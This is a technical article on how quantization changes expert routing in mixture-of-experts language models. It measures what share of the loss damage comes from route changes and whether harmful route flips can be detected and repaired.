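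Such close calls are common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a median gap at the cutoff of only 0.047 to 0.078 in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in a text-generation program and a training program, which do the same calculations with different rounding. About 10 percent of the router's decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens took a different route in at least one layer.

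Engineers often treat changed routes as harmful in themselves. *EAQuant* (2025), which proposes a quantization method for these models, calls the affected tokens misrouted and attributes a cascading loss of performance to them. Gu's experiment tests how far this is true.

### The four runs

Gu used 96 passages of Wikipedia and web text. The model read the first 64 tokens of each and then predicted the next 192 one at a time, always with the correct preceding text. To impose a route, Gu copied the choice of experts and their gate weights in every layer from another run. The damage attributed to routing therefore includes the effects of changes in gate weights as well as changes in which experts were selected.

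The table shows the rise in loss per token, in nats, for one set of runs.

| | Clean route | Quantized route |
|---|---|---|
| Clean computation | 0 (baseline) | 0.0092 |
| Quantized computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

Two of these runs are native, with the clean and quantized models each using their own routes. The other two are transplants. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying clean activity into a damaged run, which shows what restores the behaviour, and "noising" for the reverse, which shows what breaks it.

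Let $L_{QC}$ be the loss with quantized computation and the clean route, and name the other three losses in the same way. The share of the damage that passes through routing is

$$\frac{L_{QQ} - L_{QC}}{L_{QQ} - L_{CC}} = \frac{0.0757 - 0.0582}{0.0757} = \frac{0.0175}{0.0757} = 0.231$$

Gu sums the losses over all passages before dividing. Averaging per-passage shares would include absurd values from passages with almost no damage.

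The share varied between repetitions. Gu first measured 0.31 (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.41), then 0.231 in a preregistered repeat. Five more runs, each in a freshly started process, averaged 0.313 and ranged from 0.288 to 0.339. The repeat's 0.231 is well below that range, so the agreement among the five runs makes the measurement look more precise than it is. The routes caused about as much damage in the five runs (0.016 nats on average) as in the repeat (0.0175). A share of 0.313 implies that total damage in the five runs was about 0.051 nats, compared with 0.0757 in the repeat, so the shares seem to differ mainly because the rest of the damage did. Gu attributes the gap to variation between runs but does not explain why the total would vary so much.

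### Why the same route change costs more in the quantized run

Imposing the quantized routes on the clean model raises its loss by 0.0092 nats. In the quantized model, the same change of routes costs 0.0175 nats, almost twice as much. The difference is the interaction between route and computation:

$$(L_{QQ} - L_{QC}) - (L_{CQ} - L_{CC}) = 0.0175 - 0.0092 = 0.0083$$

The interaction's 95 percent interval runs from 0.0039 to 0.0124. When Gu instead rounded the activations to 8 bits, which did almost no damage, the interaction was also close to zero. The same difference of differences appears in causal mediation analysis, where *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls it the mediated interaction effect.

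Such an interaction can arise simply because errors add up. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the total error, rounding causes an error of 3, and changing the route adds an error of 1 in the same direction. The route change then raises the loss by 1 in the clean model, but by 7 in the quantized one (from 9 to 16).

The share attributed to routing therefore depends on which model receives the routes. Dividing 0.0092 by the total gives 12 percent instead of 23. The 11-point difference arises only when the routes and the computation both change, and it counts as routing under Gu's definition. Caruzzo and colleagues' split of a layer's output into routing and content terms has the same ambiguity.

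Chen, Shao and colleagues had already run the same four combinations with model weights rounded to 3 bits (*EAC-MoE*, 2025). The table gives the perplexity for each combination.

| Computation and route | Mixtral-8x7B | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, clean | 3.84 | 6.51 |
| Clean, quantized | 4.17 | 6.76 |
| Quantized, clean | 4.21 | 6.81 |
| Quantized, quantized | 4.65 | 7.17 |

When the results are converted to loss, the routing share by Gu's definition is 52 percent in Mixtral and 53 percent in the DeepSeek model. In both, the route change again raises loss more in the quantized version than in the clean one, by 0.099 nats versus 0.082 in Mixtral and 0.052 versus 0.038 in DeepSeek.

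In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded OLMoE's weights to 4 bits, which raised its loss by 0.0866 nats. Replaying the resulting expert choices through the clean model raised the loss by only 0.0023 nats, or 2.7 percent of the damage, and they concluded that the experts are substitutable. But they did not run the quantized model with the clean routes, so their design leaves out the interaction between routing and the rounded weights. Gu estimated a much larger share, with routing accounting for at least 11.5 to 12.3 percent of the damage when OLMoE's expert weights were rounded to 3 or 4 bits.

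The result also depends on the measure. Felicio froze the routes of quantized models and counted how often the most probable next token changed. Routing accounted for 7 to 15 percent of these changes at 4 bits and 48 to 66 percent at 8 bits, where fewer changes occurred. Some of the 8-bit share may come from exact ties between router logits.

### Detecting a flip and detecting harm

If about a third of the damage comes through routing, a system could try to repair only the harmful route changes, but it would have to recognise them without access to a clean run. Gu tested whether the router's margin could identify them. The margin is the logit of the last expert selected minus that of the first one left out, and a small margin should make a change of experts, or flip, more likely.

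Gu evaluated the margin by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For flip detection, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped token has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The margin's AUC was 0.772 for detecting flips in the last layer. Among the flipped tokens, its AUC was 0.490 for telling harmful flips from helpful ones, no better than chance.

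A flip counts as harmful if the quantized model predicts the token worse with its own routes than with the clean ones. By this definition, 57 percent of the flips were harmful. Tokens without a flip in the last layer were harmed almost as often (55 percent), because their routes could have changed in earlier layers. Gu assigns 45 percent of the net routing damage to tokens whose last-layer route changed and almost all of the rest to tokens whose routes changed only in earlier layers. The two groups account for 99.8 percent of the damage, but this total is not very informative if nearly every token has a changed route in some layer, as in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

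In DeepSeekMoE-16B, the harmful changes added 0.204 nats to the loss and the helpful ones removed 0.182, so the net damage is about a tenth of the harmful part. The effects also nearly cancelled in a different test on OLMoE, where Gu softened the cutoff between selected and unselected experts for all tokens, without trying to find the harmful flips. The loss changed by 0.043 nats on tokens with harmful flips and by 0.047 nats in the opposite direction on tokens with helpful ones.

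The balance is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that the router ranks routes little better than chance when the model is uncertain. In that case, replacing one expert with another that the router scored almost equally could easily help, and whether it does depends partly on which word happens to come next.

Gu also trained several classifiers to recognise harmful flips using more of the router's statistics, including recent routing history and 80 numbers drawn from all 16 layers. Their AUCs lay between 0.504 and 0.522, and every interval included 0.5. With 2,553 flipped tokens, some intervals reached almost 0.59, so the test could have missed a weak signal. None of the classifiers used the full hidden state, which might reveal more.

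### Running the repairs

Gu then imposed the clean route on only some of the tokens in 384 passages, using three policies to choose them. The first chose the tokens labelled as harmed, which requires knowing the answer in advance. The second chose the same number at random, and the third used the margin. The table shows how much damage each policy recovered, with 95 percent intervals.

| Tokens chosen by | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
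|---|---|---|
| True label | 8.9% (6.4 to 11.4) | 8.4% (6.4 to 10.6) |
| Random choice | 8.4% (5.7 to 11.1) | 6.1% (4.1 to 8.1) |
| Margin | 3.6% (1.4 to 5.9) | 4.3% (2.8 to 5.7) |

On OLMoE, using the true labels to choose tokens had no clear advantage over choosing at random (0.4 points, interval −1.8 to 2.8). On DeepSeek, the advantage was 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.7). Choosing by margin did worse than choosing at random on both models. It may favour tokens with a small margin in the last layer, while much of the damage comes from earlier layers.

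Gu describes these percentages both as shares of the harmful component and as shares of the overall routing damage. Under either description, the comparison between policies is the same, and the results still differ from what the labels seem to imply. Adding up the labels predicts that repairing only the harmed tokens would remove 100 percent of the harmful component, which is far more than 100 percent of the overall routing damage because the helpful changes would remain.

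The labels are not additive because they come from a run in which every token had its clean route. A token's prediction also depends on what attention reads from earlier tokens, so its improvement may come from repairs to those tokens. Suppose that repairing token 1 worsens its own prediction by 0.1 nats but improves that of token 2 by 0.3, while repairing token 2 has no effect. With both repaired, the total loss falls by 0.2 nats. The labels mark only token 2 as harmed, yet repairing it alone has no effect. Gu's policies avoid this error because the loss of each policy is measured in a separate run.

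### Replications and misses

The routing share was similar in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, at 0.290 (0.200 to 0.372). In OLMoE, the share was 0.429 (0.330 to 0.519) on passages that Gu had reserved for a single final test, which was higher than in any earlier run at the same setting. Harm was as hard to predict in DeepSeek (AUC 0.507) as in OLMoE.

One preregistered criterion failed on the reserved passages. Gu had predicted that, even with the true labels, the upper end of the interval for repair's recovery would be below 0.008 nats, but it was 0.0082. The estimate was only 0.0042 nats, but the result does not support the strict version of the claim that selective repair is useless. Gu had also predicted that routing's share would keep rising as the rounding became more severe. It rose to 58 percent at about 5 times the original damage, then fell to 54 percent at about 12 times.

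The result with real 4-bit storage is the weakest. Gu replaced the simulation with code that packs the cache into 4 bits, and the share was 0.194, with an interval from −0.111 to 0.394. That interval is compatible with both the simulated result and no routing damage. The code caused only 0.0082 nats of damage, about a ninth of the simulated amount, which left little damage to apportion. With 3 and 2 bits, the share fell to 0.129 and 0.090, whereas the simulation had suggested it would rise.

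The rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. In Jia and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, a dense model, plain 4-bit rounding of the cache cut the average score on five benchmarks from 75.6 percent to zero. Rotating the keys first, which spreads unusually large values over many numbers, kept the average at 73.8 percent. A routing share measured with one rounding method may therefore not hold for another.

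Gate-weight normalisation also affects the size of the routing damage. Gu switched renormalisation on in OLMoE and off in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the opposite of how each model was trained. Imposing clean routes helped under both settings in both models, but the routing damage was 7 to 10 times as large without renormalisation.

The consequences for finished answers are unclear. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the quantized cache raised OLMoE's loss but caused no measurable drop in accuracy.

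### Changed routes as a measure of damage

Counting route flips weights them all equally, although some help, some harm, and the effect of a given set of flips depends on the state of the model. The count may still correlate with damage. Across 16 ways of quantizing OLMoE, Sakthivel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.907 between the amount of route change and the rise in loss. But coarser rounding disturbs the rest of the model as well as the routes, so this correlation would appear even if the route changes did no harm.

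When Sakthivel and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the rise in loss no longer tracked the amount of route change. Quantizing everything except the routers reduced route changes by 20 percent, but the rise in loss grew slightly, from 0.0872 to 0.0979 nats. In another test, they varied how many of the unusually large activations stayed at high precision under 8-bit quantization. Route changes differed by less than 9 percent between the settings, while the rise in loss ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0535 nats.

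The number of flipped routes therefore can't establish that a quantized model is intact or that its routes are to blame for any damage. The flips do cause some harm, though, since restoring the clean routes in Gu's simulation removed about a third of the quantized model's damage. No one could have predicted that figure, or which tokens would benefit, from the flips alone.

The clean routes may not be the best ones for a quantized model either. In *GEMQ*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed Mixtral's experts to an average of 1.5 bits per weight, which raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 3.84 to 9.66. Imposing the original router logits lowered it only to 9.29, while briefly retraining the routers lowered it to 7.69. The retraining used text from the same collection, but perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages, also fell, from 23.53 to 17.18. By Gu's definition, routing accounted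 for only about 4 percent of the damage on WikiText-2, but retraining only the routers removed about a quarter of it.
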